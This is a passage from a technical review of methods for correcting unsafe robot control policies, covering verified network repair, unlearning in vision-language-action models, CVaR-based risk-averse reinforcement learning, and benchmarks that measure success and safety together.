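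The difficulty is that each ReLU unit can be on or off. NNRepLayer gives each unit a variable φ that must be 0 or 1, and adds the conditions

$$0\le h\le u\varphi,\qquad z\le h\le z-l(1-\varphi),$$

where z is the unit's input, h is its output, and l and u are known bounds on z. If φ = 1, the conditions force h = z, and if φ = 0, they force h = 0. With a squared error to minimise and some variables restricted to whole numbers, this is a mixed-integer quadratic programme. Standard solvers can find its best solution, though the time grows quickly with the number of switches. Repairing a hidden layer of 32 units on 150 samples involves 4,800 of them.

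Changing several layers at once would make the problem much harder, because it would multiply unknown weights by each other. Changing only the last layer is easiest, because no ReLU units follow it, but often no choice of its weights satisfies the rule. This happened with two of the three rules Majd and colleagues tested.

#### The prosthesis tests

The network controlled a robotic ankle for a lower-leg prosthesis. It had learned from a healthy person's walk to predict the ankle angle from the recent angles and speeds of the upper and lower leg. The tests imposed three rules:

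- The ankle angle must stay within a range, with an upper limit of 10 degrees in simulation.
- The angle may change only by a limited amount from one reading to the next.
- When the thigh is in a certain position, the ankle must avoid a certain band of angles, as a doctor might ask for to protect a joint.

In each table cell, the first figure is the share of unsafe samples that became safe, and the second is the share of test samples that went from safe to unsafe. All figures are averages over 50 runs. REASSURE is an earlier method that adds a small patch network for each faulty region of inputs.

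| Rule | NNRepLayer | Fine-tuning | Retraining | REASSURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range of angles | 99% / 0.09% | 97% / 0.95% | 98% / 0.65% | 97% / 0% |
| Change per reading | 98% / 0.19% | 88% / 2.47% | 98% / 0.28% | 19% / 85% |
| Forbidden band | 93% / 0.11% | 72% / 0.27% | 76% / 0.12% | No solution |

NNRepLayer's clearest advantage is on the forbidden band. On the first two rules, retraining from scratch did almost as well, but both retraining and fine-tuning required someone to write a safe target for every faulty sample. Because the network has a single output, an engineer could also enforce these rules on every input by clipping it, but the table doesn't include that option.

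A healthy volunteer then used an adapter to walk on the prosthesis for ten minutes. The repaired networks' outputs stayed between −14 and 24 degrees and within a limit on their rate of change, even when the volunteer's gait differed from the recorded one.

Despite these results, NNRepLayer guarantees the rule only for the 150 samples used in the repair. To cover a whole region of inputs, Majd and colleagues propose alternating repair with a verifier, a program that checks the rule for every input in the region. Any violations it finds are added to the next repair. If this loop ends, the rule holds throughout the region, but they don't prove that it ends. Solving the optimisation problem can also take up to 10 hours for a layer of 256 units.

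### Repair guided by a verifier

All three rules for the prosthesis concern a single output, but a collision can result from an action taken many steps earlier, as with the cart that was moving too fast to stop before the wall. In such cases, the repair has to change what the policy does before a collision becomes unavoidable.

Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, do this with an algorithm called ReachECO. It works on controllers that divide the possible states into box-shaped cells and give one fixed action per cell. The algorithm proceeds as follows:

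1. From a set of starting states, a verifier calculates boxes that contain every state the robot could reach one step later, then two steps later, and so on.
2. If the robot could enter an unsafe state, the algorithm searches for a different action at the step before.
3. If no action works, it goes back another step and searches for a plan that stays safe for one step longer.
4. A solver then picks one action for each cell so that all the repairs found so far hold together, with a preference for actions close to the original ones.
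5. The verifier starts again from the earliest step that the repair affects.

Step 4 is necessary because two separate repairs may require different actions in the same cell. The finished controller is

$$\pi'(x)=\pi_0(x)+\Delta_{q(x)},$$

where π₀ is the original controller, q(x) is the cell that contains the state x, and Δ is the stored correction, which is zero for every unrepaired cell. The controller's outputs outside the repaired cells therefore stay exactly the same.

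Kresse and colleagues prove that any controller the algorithm certifies is safe from every starting state, up to the number of steps checked. If the set of reachable states stops growing, the controller is safe for all time. They also prove that the algorithm always stops and returns either a certified controller or "unknown". With an exhaustive search, it finds a repair whenever one exists that the verifier could confirm. These guarantees don't apply if the real robot can move in ways that the model of its motion leaves out.

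They repaired controllers for three simulated systems: a car that follows another car, a spacecraft that docks, and a car that steers around two obstacles.

| System | Controllers certified | Cells changed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following car | 5 of 5 | 12.6% on average | 19 seconds |
| Docking spacecraft | 3 of 3 | 0, 5 and 3,309 | 15 to 65 minutes |
| Steering car | 1 of 1 | 39 | 42 seconds |

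The docking controller with 3,309 changed cells had been unsafe in 24% of sampled runs, but those cells made up less than 0.001% of its total. For the car-following controller, the starting states excluded those from which a crash was unavoidable. When the algorithm was given these excluded states in advance, it changed 8% of the cells. Fine-tuning the same controllers until they passed verification changed 97% of the cells.

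The original steering controller had no unsafe runs in 1,000 trials, but the verifier could not certify it. Some of the cells that ReachECO changed lie where the car almost never goes. They may contain real but rare failures, or the verifier's boxes may have included states that the car can't reach. In the second case, the repair makes a proof possible but doesn't fix any real failure.

These systems are small; the car-following one has only two variables, the distance to the car ahead and the cars' relative speed. Dividing each of the cube task's 21 inputs into ten intervals would give 10²¹ cells. ReachECO only examines the cells the robot might reach, but the sets of reachable states also become harder to compute as inputs are added. Kresse and colleagues name scaling to more dimensions as the most important open problem. Their controllers are also circuits of small lookup tables, so an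 engineer with an ordinary network would first have to train a controller of this type.

### Unlearning in vision-language-action models

These proofs are far from feasible for VLA models because the models are large and take camera images as input. Researchers have instead applied machine unlearning to VLA models, which tries to remove selected knowledge or behaviour from a trained model without retraining it from scratch.

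Removing a behaviour is a different goal from meeting a constraint. A constraint, such as not hitting the red cube, applies in every state. Unlearning uses examples of one behaviour, such as the straight push, to make the model less likely to repeat it. The arm could stop using the straight push and still hit the red cube from another side. The examples also don't contain a safe alternative, so it has to come from the behaviours the model keeps.

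#### VLA-Forget

Ranjan and Polyzou (2026), in *VLA-Forget*, divide the data into a forget set with the unwanted behaviour, a retain set with behaviour to keep, and a boundary set of similar scenes that the change should not affect. Training minimises

$$\mathcal L_{\text{retain}}+\lambda_1\mathcal L_{\text{features}}-\lambda_2\mathcal L_{\text{forget}}-\lambda_3\mathcal L_{\text{mismatch}}.$$

The first term is the error on the retain set, plus a penalty for moving away from the original model on that set. The second keeps the model's internal representation of the retained and boundary scenes stable. The last two measure the error on the forget set and the distance from the original model's answers on that set. Both have minus signs, so training increases them.

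The method changes the model in three stages, one each for the part that processes images, the part that links images to language, and the language part that outputs actions. At each stage, it picks the layers that matter most for the forget set and least for the retain set. It trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights frozen, so an engineer can undo the change.

The table compares the results on OpenVLA with those of two other methods. Gradient ascent only increases the error on the forget set, and NPO is a gentler method from work on language models. A violation here is an unsafe or disallowed response to an instruction meant to provoke one. It need not involve a collision.

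| Method | Drop in accuracy, forget set | Drop in accuracy, retain set | Task success | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.89 | 0.45 | 40% | 5% |
| NPO | 0.83 | 0.23 | 74% | 8% |
| VLA-Forget | 0.88 | 0.21 | 78% | 5% |

Gradient ascent removes unsafe behaviour as well as VLA-Forget does, but it damages much of the model's other behaviour because its objective does nothing to protect it. VLA-Forget preserves more, though its accuracy on the retained behaviour still fell by 0.21. The comparison doesn't include a success or violation rate for the unmodified model, so we can't tell how much safer the model became. Changing only one part of the model left more violations, from 8% when it was the language part to 15% when it was the part that links images to language.

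The unwanted behaviour can also return when a model is compressed, which engineers often do by storing its weights with fewer bits so that it runs on smaller hardware. After compression to 4 bits per weight, violations rose from 5% to 8% with VLA-Forget and from 5% to 16% with gradient ascent. Ranjan and Polyzou say that their method does not guarantee erasure, and they leave open whether it removes the underlying knowledge or only suppresses its expression.

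#### Unlearning sparse features

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models*, look for the unwanted behaviour inside the network. They target a common failure they call state hallucination, in which the robot closes its gripper on empty air and then carries on as if it held the object. This is a fault in the skill and not in itself a safety violation, but their work shows how precisely one can remove a recurring behaviour.

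The SOUL method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes the VLA model's internal activity as a combination of 100 active features out of a possible 4,096. SOUL compares successful runs, hallucinated failures and other failures to find features that are unusually active in each kind. It then trains the VLA model to weaken five features linked to hallucination and strengthen five linked to success, each in a particular region of the image, such as the gripper.

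| Model and benchmark | Runs with hallucination, before | After | Task success, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Plus | 70% | 44% | 26% | 58% |
| π0.5, RoboCasa | 40% | 23% | 42% | 54% |

Gradient ascent made hallucination more common in both tests and reduced the success rates to 0% and 5%. A model trained only to avoid the actions it took in a failed run doesn't learn where the object is. Most of SOUL's benefit came from weakening the harmful features. Hallucination averaged 55% across the two tests originally, 34% with the full method, and 37% without the term that strengthens the useful features.

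The edit also damaged some working behaviour. On average, 89% of the tasks and individual stages that had gone well before the edit still went well after it. In 50 runs on a real Franka arm, the share that succeeded without hallucination rose by 20 percentage points.

SOUL depends on a failure having a recognisable pattern inside the network. An empty grasp seems to have one, but a collision may not. The same reach can be safe or unsafe depending on what is in its way, and a policy that never learned to detect obstacles may have no feature that separates the two cases.

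## Average harm and rare disasters: what risk-averse means

Suppose an engineer tests two corrected policies for 100 runs each. Policy A causes 5 units of harm in every run. Policy B causes no harm in 95 runs and 100 units in each of the other five. Both average 5 units per run, so both meet a limit of 5 on average harm. Over the worst ten runs of each policy, A still averages 5, but B averages 50 because five of those runs are disasters and five are harmless.

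This average over the worst tenth is the conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level 0.1. For any fraction α of worst runs,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\min_{\nu}\Big\{\nu+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,C-\nu)\big]\Big\},$$

where C is the cost of a run. At the minimum, ν is the cost at which the worst fraction begins. For B at α = 0.1, ν is 0 and the expectation is 5, which gives 5/0.1 = 50. At α = 0.05 B's CVaR is 100, and at α = 1 CVaR is the ordinary average.

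In the strict sense, a risk-averse method gives bad outcomes more weight than their probability alone would, so it may prefer a policy that costs 8 in every run to one with a lower average cost but a small chance of disaster. A limit on the average cost is risk-neutral, however low the designer sets it. The dual-agent method uses such a limit, so its "risk-averse counterparts" are risk-averse only in the loose sense.

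A limit on average cost does restrict the tail a little. Costs are never negative, so CVaR can't exceed the average divided by α. Policy B reaches this maximum, and a trained policy nearly reached it in a test by Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*. A simulated robot had to reach a goal near a hazardous area, with a cost of 1 for each step spent there and a limit of 15 per episode.

| Training | Average cost | Average cost, worst tenth | Average return |
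|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 21.7 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
| Limit on the average | 14.3 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
| Limit on CVaR, α = 0.9 | 4.2 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
| Limit on CVaR, α = 0.5 | 1.8 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| Limit on CVaR, α = 0.1 | 1.4 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

The average limit reduced the average cost by a third but multiplied the cost of the worst tenth of runs by 2.5. Those runs account for 14.2 of the average cost of 14.3, so the other nine tenths had almost no cost, as with policy B. Only the strictest tail limit kept the cost of the worst tenth below 15, and it earned the lowest return in the table because the robot stayed well away from the hazard.

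The figures combine 100 test runs from each of three training runs, so one bad training run could explain much of the 141.8. CPO also limits the average, and its figure for the worst tenth of test runs was 58.3. Limiting the average can therefore leave a very bad tail, but doesn't always.

### Learning the whole range of costs

An ordinary safety critic predicts only the expected cost, so it can't distinguish A from B. A distributional critic also learns how the cost varies from run to run. A common type, the quantile critic, outputs the costs at fixed percentiles. An older type fixes the possible costs in advance and learns their probabilities, so it is less accurate when an outcome falls outside the chosen range, as *Risk-Sensitive Mission Planning for Multi-Target On-Orbit Inspection via Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.

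With 20 outputs, each represents 5% of runs. For policy B, 19 outputs should be 0 and one should be 100. Their average is 5, the value an ordinary critic would predict. The average of the two highest is 50, which is the CVaR at level 0.1.

The critic learns the values at these ranks from an asymmetric error. At the 90% rank, an estimate that is too low counts nine times as much as one that is too high, so the estimate settles where only a tenth of outcomes lie above it. As in an ordinary critic, the training targets are computed partly from the critic's outputs for the next state.

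The WCSAC algorithm uses a simpler critic, which learns only the mean and variance of the cost and assumes that costs follow a bell curve. CVaR at level 0.1 is then the mean plus about 1.75 standard deviations. For Policy B, which has a standard deviation of 21.8, the bell-curve estimate is about 43, while the true value is 50. At level 0.05, the estimate is 50 and the true value is 100. The assumption works badly for costs that are usually zero and occasionally huge, as collision costs often are.

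### Trust-region methods

*TRC* (Kim and Oh, 2023) adapts CPO to limit the CVaR of the cost instead of its average. It also assumes that the cost follows a bell curve, so it needs one critic for the expected cost and one for the expected squared cost. As in CPO, a bound on the KL divergence keeps each update within a trust region around the current policy. If no policy in this region meets the limit, the update only reduces CVaR.

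The algorithm predicts the new policy's CVaR from the old policy's runs. Kim and Oh prove that the true value exceeds the prediction by at most an amount that grows with the distance between the policies. The algorithm ignores this amount so that its steps can be a useful size, so the proof doesn't guarantee that each update is safe.

Kim and Oh trained a wheeled Jackal robot in simulation and ran it for ten episodes among real obstacles. It hit nothing with TRC and hit an obstacle in four episodes with CPO. It also hit nothing with WCSAC, but its return was negative, compared with 12.5 for TRC. Ten episodes is a very small sample, and TRC also violated the safety rule less often on average, on 0.4% of steps against 28% for CPO, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of limiting the tail. They also calculated the CVaR they reported from the bell curve instead of averaging the worst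 episodes, so it may miss the kind of tail that policy B has.

### A tail limit for an existing policy

To correct an existing policy in a strictly risk-averse way, one can replace the safety limit in the minimum-deviation problem:

$$\min_{\pi}\ D(\pi,\pi_B)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)\le d.$$

For a single choice of action and the reverse KL, the reweighting formula becomes

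$$\pi^*(a)\ \propto\ \pi_B(a)\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lambda}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,C-\nu)\,\big|\,a\big]\Big).$$

Suppose the baseline policy behaves like A in half its runs and like B in the rest. The average-cost formula multiplies both probabilities by exp(−5λ), so they stay equal for any λ. In the tail version with α = 0.1 and ν = 5, A has no excess cost, while B has an expected excess of 0.05 × 95 = 4.75. With λ = 0.05, the probability of B falls from 50% to 8.5%. The average cost is still 5, but the CVaR falls from about 29 to 9.

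The same replacement works in fine-tuning with a reward. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) adds a CVaR limit to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. It updates the policy with λ and ν fixed, collects new runs, and then updates λ and ν. The limit applies to individual steps, so a limit on speed, for example, restricts the robot's fastest moments. Limiting the worst episodes is harder, because a step only matters if the episode's total cost exceeds ν. The best action can then depend on how much cost the robot has already incurred, which an existing policy usually doesn't observe.

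No published method seems to apply a tail limit directly to a frozen, unsafe robot policy. Kim and Oh came close in one simulated task. They first trained a controller to walk a four-legged robot to a goal without obstacles, then trained a second policy, under a CVaR limit, to choose intermediate goals for this controller among hazards. The robot kept its walking skill and violated the safety rule on 0.4% of steps, compared with 2.1% when CPO trained the second policy. But the second policy had to learn navigation from scratch, and it corrected only the robot's route, leaving its leg movements to the original controller.

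Safety filters are another partial solution. *DiffCVaR* (2026) describes filters that apply CVaR to the predicted movements of obstacles. Such a filter could run behind a frozen policy, but it limits the risk of the robot's next movements, not the tail of its cost over an episode. With a fixed risk level, it can also become too cautious in a crowd.

Outside robotics, researchers already fine-tune existing models based on their best or worst outcomes. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a language model on the worst fraction of its responses. *Efficient Tail-Aware Generative Optimization via Flow Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that CVaR fine-tuning of flow models can take little more compute than ordinary fine-tuning. Its method is mainly meant to produce unusually good outcomes, but it also supports risk aversion. Since many robot policies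 are flow models, the method may be a practical starting point.

### Few samples of rare events

If a disaster happens once in 1,000 runs, a test of 100 runs has a 90% chance of missing it. If the rate is 1%, about one test in twenty will still get through 300 runs without a disaster, so a clean test of that length doesn't rule out a 1% rate. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) finds, under assumptions about the shape of the tail, that the squared relative error of a CVaR constraint estimate is at most of the order of 1/(αN), where α is the fraction of outcomes in the tail and N is the number of runs. Under this bound, which can be loose, a tail ten times as rare may need ten times as many runs for the same accuracy.

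Assuming a bell curve avoids some of this difficulty because every run then helps estimate the tail, but the estimate is wrong when the tail has an unusual shape. Two competing algorithms in Kim and Oh's tests estimated CVaR directly from sampled runs, and both had unstable costs and scores near or below zero. Kim and Oh attribute this to noisy tail estimates.

Reusing old experience provides more samples, but most of them come from earlier policies. In *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (Kim and Oh, 2022), treating this data as if it came from the current policy led to more violations. The method therefore weights each recorded action by the new policy's probability of taking it divided by the old policy's. If the old policy took a risky action half the time and the new one takes it one time in twenty, each example gets a weight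 of 0.1. An action whose probability rises from 1% to 50% gets a weight of 50, so one unusual recording can distort the estimate. To limit this distortion, the method restricts updates when the current policy differs greatly from those that recorded the data.

When Kim and Oh increased the batch for each update from 2,000 to 10,000 recorded steps, violations during training fell from about 85,000 to 28,000.

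A simulator can also generate rare events deliberately. In *Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion via Risk-Averse Policy Learning*, Shi, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained 4,096 simulated four-legged robots at once. Whenever a robot tilted too far or strained a joint, it had a 1 in 10,000 chance of receiving a large penalty. A penalty of 100 lowers the average reward per step by only 0.01, but it shows up in the tail of the distribution. A critic with 64 outputs learned this distribution, and the policy maximised the average of the worse half.

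In simulation, this policy survived walking off a 40 cm platform in 93% of attempts, compared with 14% for a policy trained the ordinary way. At 45 cm, the figures were 31% and 14%. The contribution of the rare penalties is unclear, because averaging over the worse half of outcomes can at most double their weight.

### Policies with an adjustable risk setting

*Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Schneider, Frey and colleagues, 2023) describes a policy for the four-legged robot ANYmal that receives a risk setting along with its speed command. The setting varied at random during training, and a quantile critic evaluated each action according to that setting. An operator can therefore make the robot more cautious without retraining it. The work builds on a 2019 method by Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov that gave a policy its risk level as an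 input.

An existing policy without such an input needs further training to gain this flexibility, whereas the adjustable residual filter works alongside a frozen policy.

The main version of the method uses the Wang measure, which keeps all the outcomes but changes their weights, instead of CVaR. At the most cautious setting used in training, the worse half of outcomes gets 93% of the weight. A version with CVaR performed worse, possibly because CVaR ignores part of the distribution, though each version had only one training run.

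The real ANYmal robot was commanded to climb steps of two heights. The table shows how many times it refused, tried and failed, or succeeded.

| Setting | 27 cm: refused / failed / succeeded | 41 cm: refused / failed / succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2 / 4 / 2 | 6 / 1 / 0 |
| Neutral | 1 / 6 / 1 | 0 / 7 / 0 |
| Risk-seeking | 0 / 3 / 5 | 0 / 7 / 0 |

(These counts come from the published percentages, which fit eight tries per setting at 27 cm and seven at 41 cm. The paper's text gives the reverse.)

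On the higher step, which the robot never climbed, the cautious setting replaced most failures with refusals. On the lower step, the risk-seeking setting had the fewest failures, perhaps because a determined attempt is more likely to succeed than a hesitant one. A cautious setting is therefore not always the safest, although these samples are very small.

#### Choosing the setting automatically

In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Zeng and Dixit (2025) trained separate policies for different risk levels, all on flat ground. Each policy maximised its average return while keeping the CVaR of the return, here the average of the lowest returns, above a moving limit. They compared these policies with a standard PPO policy.

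The policies were then tested in eight altered simulations, and the headline claim of nearly twice PPO's performance held in only two of them. With drifting speed measurements or delayed commands, the most cautious policy (α = 0.05) achieved nearly twice PPO's average and tail returns. Lower values of α also helped on rough ground and against pushes. A moderate α of 0.25 was best with altered friction or outdated observations, and PPO was best on a slope and with altered motor gains.

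On a real Unitree Go2 robot, all the policies succeeded on flat ground. Results differed between the other two surfaces, a ramp and artificial grass with hidden soft cones.

| Policy | Success, ramp | Success, grass | Reward per second, ramp | Reward per second, grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.05 | 55% | 85% | 0.95 | 1.01 |
| α = 0.25 | 70% | 60% | 1.32 | 1.14 |
| PPO | 30% | 55% | 1.18 | 1.09 |

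The success rates don't match the stated 15 trials per condition, so they are best read as approximate.

Zeng and Dixit use a bandit algorithm to choose among these policies. It runs one policy for a short episode, records the reward, then picks the policy with the highest average reward plus a bonus for uncertainty. On flat ground and the ramp, it settled on the policy with the highest reward within about two minutes. On grass, it didn't settle on the cautious policy, although that policy kept the robot upright most often. The bandit selects for the highest average reward, so its choice among risk-averse policies is itself risk-neutral. Zeng and Dixit acknowledge that it doesn't account for the risk of running a policy or favour safer policies with lower rewards.

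Shi and colleagues' robot instead switches from a neutral policy to a cautious one when predicted risk rises, measured by the gap between the critic's 25% and 75% quantiles. On a simulated track with easy and difficult sections, switching gave higher returns than the fixed policies they tested. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, train with many weightings of outcomes, then prepare for the worst of these weightings at deployment.

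### Random outcomes and ignorant models

Suppose a robot's wheel slips at random in one run out of twenty. Researchers call this randomness in outcomes aleatoric uncertainty, and more data can't remove it. With enough runs, a distributional critic learns the slip rate, and CVaR reflects it. But if the robot trained only on dry floors and meets a wet one, the critic may predict only low costs, which would make CVaR low too. This problem comes from epistemic uncertainty, which is ignorance about the world that more data can reduce.

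The spread of a quantile critic's outputs is meant to indicate randomness, so a narrow spread doesn't show that the critic was trained on similar situations. Planners that sample possible futures have the same problem. *RCSP* (2026) chooses a robot's movements by averaging the riskiest futures in its model, and doesn't claim safety if the model is wrong. Detecting gaps in training requires a separate check, such as SEVI's measure of how much evidence supports a risk estimate.

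A limit on CVaR still gives some protection when conditions change. CVaR at level α equals the highest average cost that could result if no outcome became more than 1/α times as likely. At α = 0.05, it covers a change that makes disasters up to 20 times as common. This may help explain why the most cautious of Zeng and Dixit's policies coped well with drifting measurements and delayed commands. But a hazard that never occurred in training adds nothing to CVaR at any level, because multiplying a probability of zero by 1/α leaves it at zero.

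## What remains of the original skills

An engineer who wants a corrected robot arm to keep its skill may mean any of four things:

- Similar actions: where the original policy was already safe, the arm moves as it did before.
- Task success: the green cube still reaches its spot.
- Manner of execution: the push is about as fast and smooth as it was.
- Competence elsewhere: if the arm could also open drawers, it still can after someone has corrected its push.

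Almost every study of correction reports task success. Few report how far the new actions are from the old ones, although many methods use that distance in training. One exception is Kresse and colleagues, who count the cells they changed.

How a robot carries out its task gets even less attention. Zhou and colleagues recorded the speed of their repaired car, and Ma and colleagues measured smoothness in the task where an arm moves one bottle past another. Their score is a logarithmic measure of jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, and values closer to zero mean smoother motion. It improved from −22.99 with ordinary fine-tuning to −18.35 with the safeguard. The safeguard also starts generation from noise near the arm's current posture, but that change alone gave −22.55 and no successful episodes. The safeguard therefore made the arm move more smoothly, at least in simulation. A real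 arm might have to pause while the safeguard computes each chunk.

For a model that can do many tasks, competence outside the safety training is the hardest thing to test. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing it in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*. They forbid a whole task, such as putting a wine bottle on a rack, instead of setting a cost limit, and train the model to hold still when given that instruction. For every recorded moment of the forbidden task, the training target is no arm motion and an unchanged gripper. The model also keeps training on the original demonstrations of the other nine tasks in the set.

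Success on those nine tasks fell only from 99.2% to 96.9% in one simulated set and from 94.2% to 93.1% in another. When Liu and colleagues left these tasks out of training, success on them fell to zero in both sets. The model kept its other skills because it rehearsed them, so we can't tell from these results what happens to a skill it doesn't rehearse.

### Counting success and safety together

A robot arm can have a high safety rate simply because it never moves and so never hits the red cube. It can also have a high success rate despite a collision in every run.

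Reporting success and safety rates separately only partly solves this. A robot that succeeds in 70% of runs and stays safe in 70% may do both in anywhere from 40% to 70% of runs. Wu and colleagues report separate rates for PACT. With π0.5, success rose from 56% to 81% and safety from 37% to 62%. The share of runs that were both successful and safe was therefore at most 37% before and at least 43% after, so it must have risen. With Diffusion Policy, the same calculation gives at most 41% before and at least 38% after. The share probably rose there too, but the two rates are also consistent with a small fall.

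### ManiGuard

*ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that scores success and safety independently on 200 simulated household tasks for a Franka arm. At every step, a program checks the simulator's state against written rules, including rules about order, such as keeping a jar on the table until its lid is closed. The program records violations but never stops the run, so a robot can break a rule and still complete the task.

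The table describes the six task families. Its last two columns give results for π0.5 after fine-tuning.

| Family | Tasks | What the robot must do | What it must avoid | Safe completion | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clutter | 55 | Take an object out of crowded tableware | Dropping, toppling or spilling | 80% | 0% |
| Cabinet | 35 | Put an object into a drawer | Dropping or toppling anything | 0% | 30% |
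| Stack | 28 | Stack objects in order | Dropping or toppling anything | 20% | 25% |
| Lid | 30 | Cap a container and carry it | Carrying it uncapped | 10% | 2% |
| Jar | 26 | Close a jar and carry it | Lifting it open, tipping or dropping it | 27% | 38% |
| Dusty | 26 | Clean a container, then pour in food | Touching or dropping the food | 0% | 27% |

To identify robots that are safe only because they do nothing, Peng and colleagues count a run as "engaged" once any part of the arm touches an object that matters to the task. The share of runs with a violation is the share of engaged runs multiplied by the violation rate among those runs.

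They fine-tuned each model on 40 demonstrations per task, all of them successful and free of violations. The next table compares three off-the-shelf models with their fine-tuned versions. (Some entries follow from the published rates by arithmetic.)

| Model | Engaged runs | Violations, all runs | Violations, engaged runs | Safe completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 41% → 84% | 22% → 18% | 54% → 21% | 0.3% → 29.8% |
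| π0 | 56% → 96% | 17% → 24% | 30% → 25% | 0.2% → 27.0% |
| SmolVLA | 33% → 89% | 17% → 37% | 51% → 42% | 0% → 7.5% |

The off-the-shelf π0 model broke a rule in only 17% of runs, but in 44% of runs it never touched anything relevant. Fine-tuning nearly doubled the number of runs in which it touched something relevant. Those runs were somewhat safer than before, but there were so many more of them that violations rose overall. Fine-tuning therefore makes π0 look more dangerous to anyone who looks only at the overall safety rate.

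A fourth model, GR00T N1.6, had no off-the-shelf version to compare it with. Across the four fine-tuned models, 21% to 42% of engaged runs still broke a rule, as did 6% to 21% of successful runs. No model safely completed more than 2% of the Cabinet or Dusty runs.

The rise in safe completion also comes more from skill than from caution. Of π0.5's 179 safe completions in 600 runs, 132 were in Clutter, where no model broke a rule even before fine-tuning. In the other five families, π0.5 completed 11% of runs safely. The baseline models could hardly do the tasks, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of safe demonstrations from the effect of having any demonstrations at all.

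*ManiGuard* can't show how much of an existing skill survives correction, because the models it tested had almost none to begin with. It also doesn't test the models' competence on other tasks, because each task family had its own fine-tuned model. A study of correction could still use its measures to detect a policy that has become safer by avoiding the task.

When Peng and colleagues increased the number of demonstrations of the same type from 8 to 40 per task, π0.5 completed more Clutter tasks, but safe completion in Cabinet stayed near zero. They suggest that such tasks need demonstrations of near-failures and recoveries, which a dataset of only clean successes lacks.

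Three of the models also ran on a real arm, in 12 conditions of 30 runs each. Safe completion in simulation predicted safe completion on the real arm well, with a correlation of 0.88. The correlation for violation rates was 0.09, so a simulated violation rate is a poor predictor of the real one. The real scenes only approximated the simulated ones, and a person, rather than the program, judged the violations.

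### When correction lowers success and when it raises it

Correction can turn successful runs into failures. If the robot needs 48 of the 50 steps allowed for the cube task, a three-step detour makes it run out of time. A filter can block safe actions, as in Mootz and colleagues' maze. The corrected movement can also take the robot into unfamiliar states, as on Hu and colleagues' longest tasks.

Correcting an unsafe policy makes it succeed more often when the hazard was also causing failures. For example, Hu and colleagues' unfiltered arm knocked obstacles in front of its target.

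The net effect on the success rate depends on how many failures there are to recover. Suppose the original arm succeeds in 50% of runs and fails in another 30% because it hits something. A correction that turns two thirds of those failures into successes but spoils a tenth of the old successes raises the success rate by 20 − 5 = 15 percentage points. If the arm already succeeds in 95% of runs, the same correction lowers the success rate, because it spoils 9.5 points of successes and there are at most 5 points of failures to recover.

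For each study, the table gives before-and-after figures for either one experiment or an average. The studies use different tasks and define success and safety differently, so the table can't be used to rank the methods.

| Study | Correction | Task success | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Dual-agent method, simulated arm | Safe success, about 50% → 80% | Included in safe success |
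| Tayal and Nambi | ShieldVLA, average of five simulated environments | Safe success, 22% → 50% | Cost per episode, 28.0 → 3.7 |
| Wu and colleagues | PACT on π0.5, simulated | 56% → 81% | Safe attempts, 37% → 62% |
| *SafeDojo* | Practice in a video model, real arms | 20% → 76% | Safe success, 10% → 70% |
| Peng and colleagues | Safe demonstrations for π0.5, simulated | 2% → 32% | Runs without a violation, 78% → 83% |
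| Hu and colleagues | Barrier filter on π0.5, simulated | 58% → 68% | Collision-free runs, 17% → 69% |
| Mootz and colleagues | Filter with a separate encoder, simulated maze | 72% → 72% | Episodes with contact, 48% → about 7% |
| Ma and colleagues | Safeguard with a collision checker, simulated arm | 43% → 37% | Safe steps, 78% → 100% |
| Chuang and colleagues | Residual filter, real hand with motion capture | 95% → 92% | Drops in 1,200 goals, 16 → 4 |
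| Liu and colleagues | Forbidding one task, simulated arm | Other tasks, 99% → 97% | Forbidden task completed after a mid-run takeover, 100% → 3% |

In some papers, the "before" policy is not the untouched original. Zhang and colleagues use the original policy with a safety layer. Tayal and Nambi, and also Ma and colleagues, each use a model fine-tuned without their own safety method.

Policies that started with low success rates improved the most, which is consistent with their having more failures to prevent, but they also received more training on the task. In the *SafeDojo* experiment, practice in a video model that ignored safety was enough to raise success from 20% to 66%, so most of the gain to 76% may not have come from avoiding the box. Hu and colleagues give better evidence that hazards cause failures, because their filter raised π0.5's success without changing its weights. With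 the robot hand, which was already reaching 95% of its goals, the filter prevented more successes than it added.

### Less forgetting doesn't mean more safety

Methods that preserve old skills could in principle also preserve safe behavior learned earlier. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez et al., 2026) tested this on policies that learned a sequence of changing tasks. The study didn't start from a pre-trained unsafe policy, but it addresses the same problem of changing a network without losing what it has learned.

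In one test, a simulated two-legged runner must obey a speed limit while it loses and regains its legs. In another, a simulated arm closes a tap, pushes a button and shuts a drawer, then repeats the sequence. A coffee mug stands in its way, and the cost at each step is the mug's tilt in degrees. The table shows some of the results for the arm. Forgetting is the skill lost on a task before it repeats, divided by the skill gained on it.

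| Training method | Success | Forgetting | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
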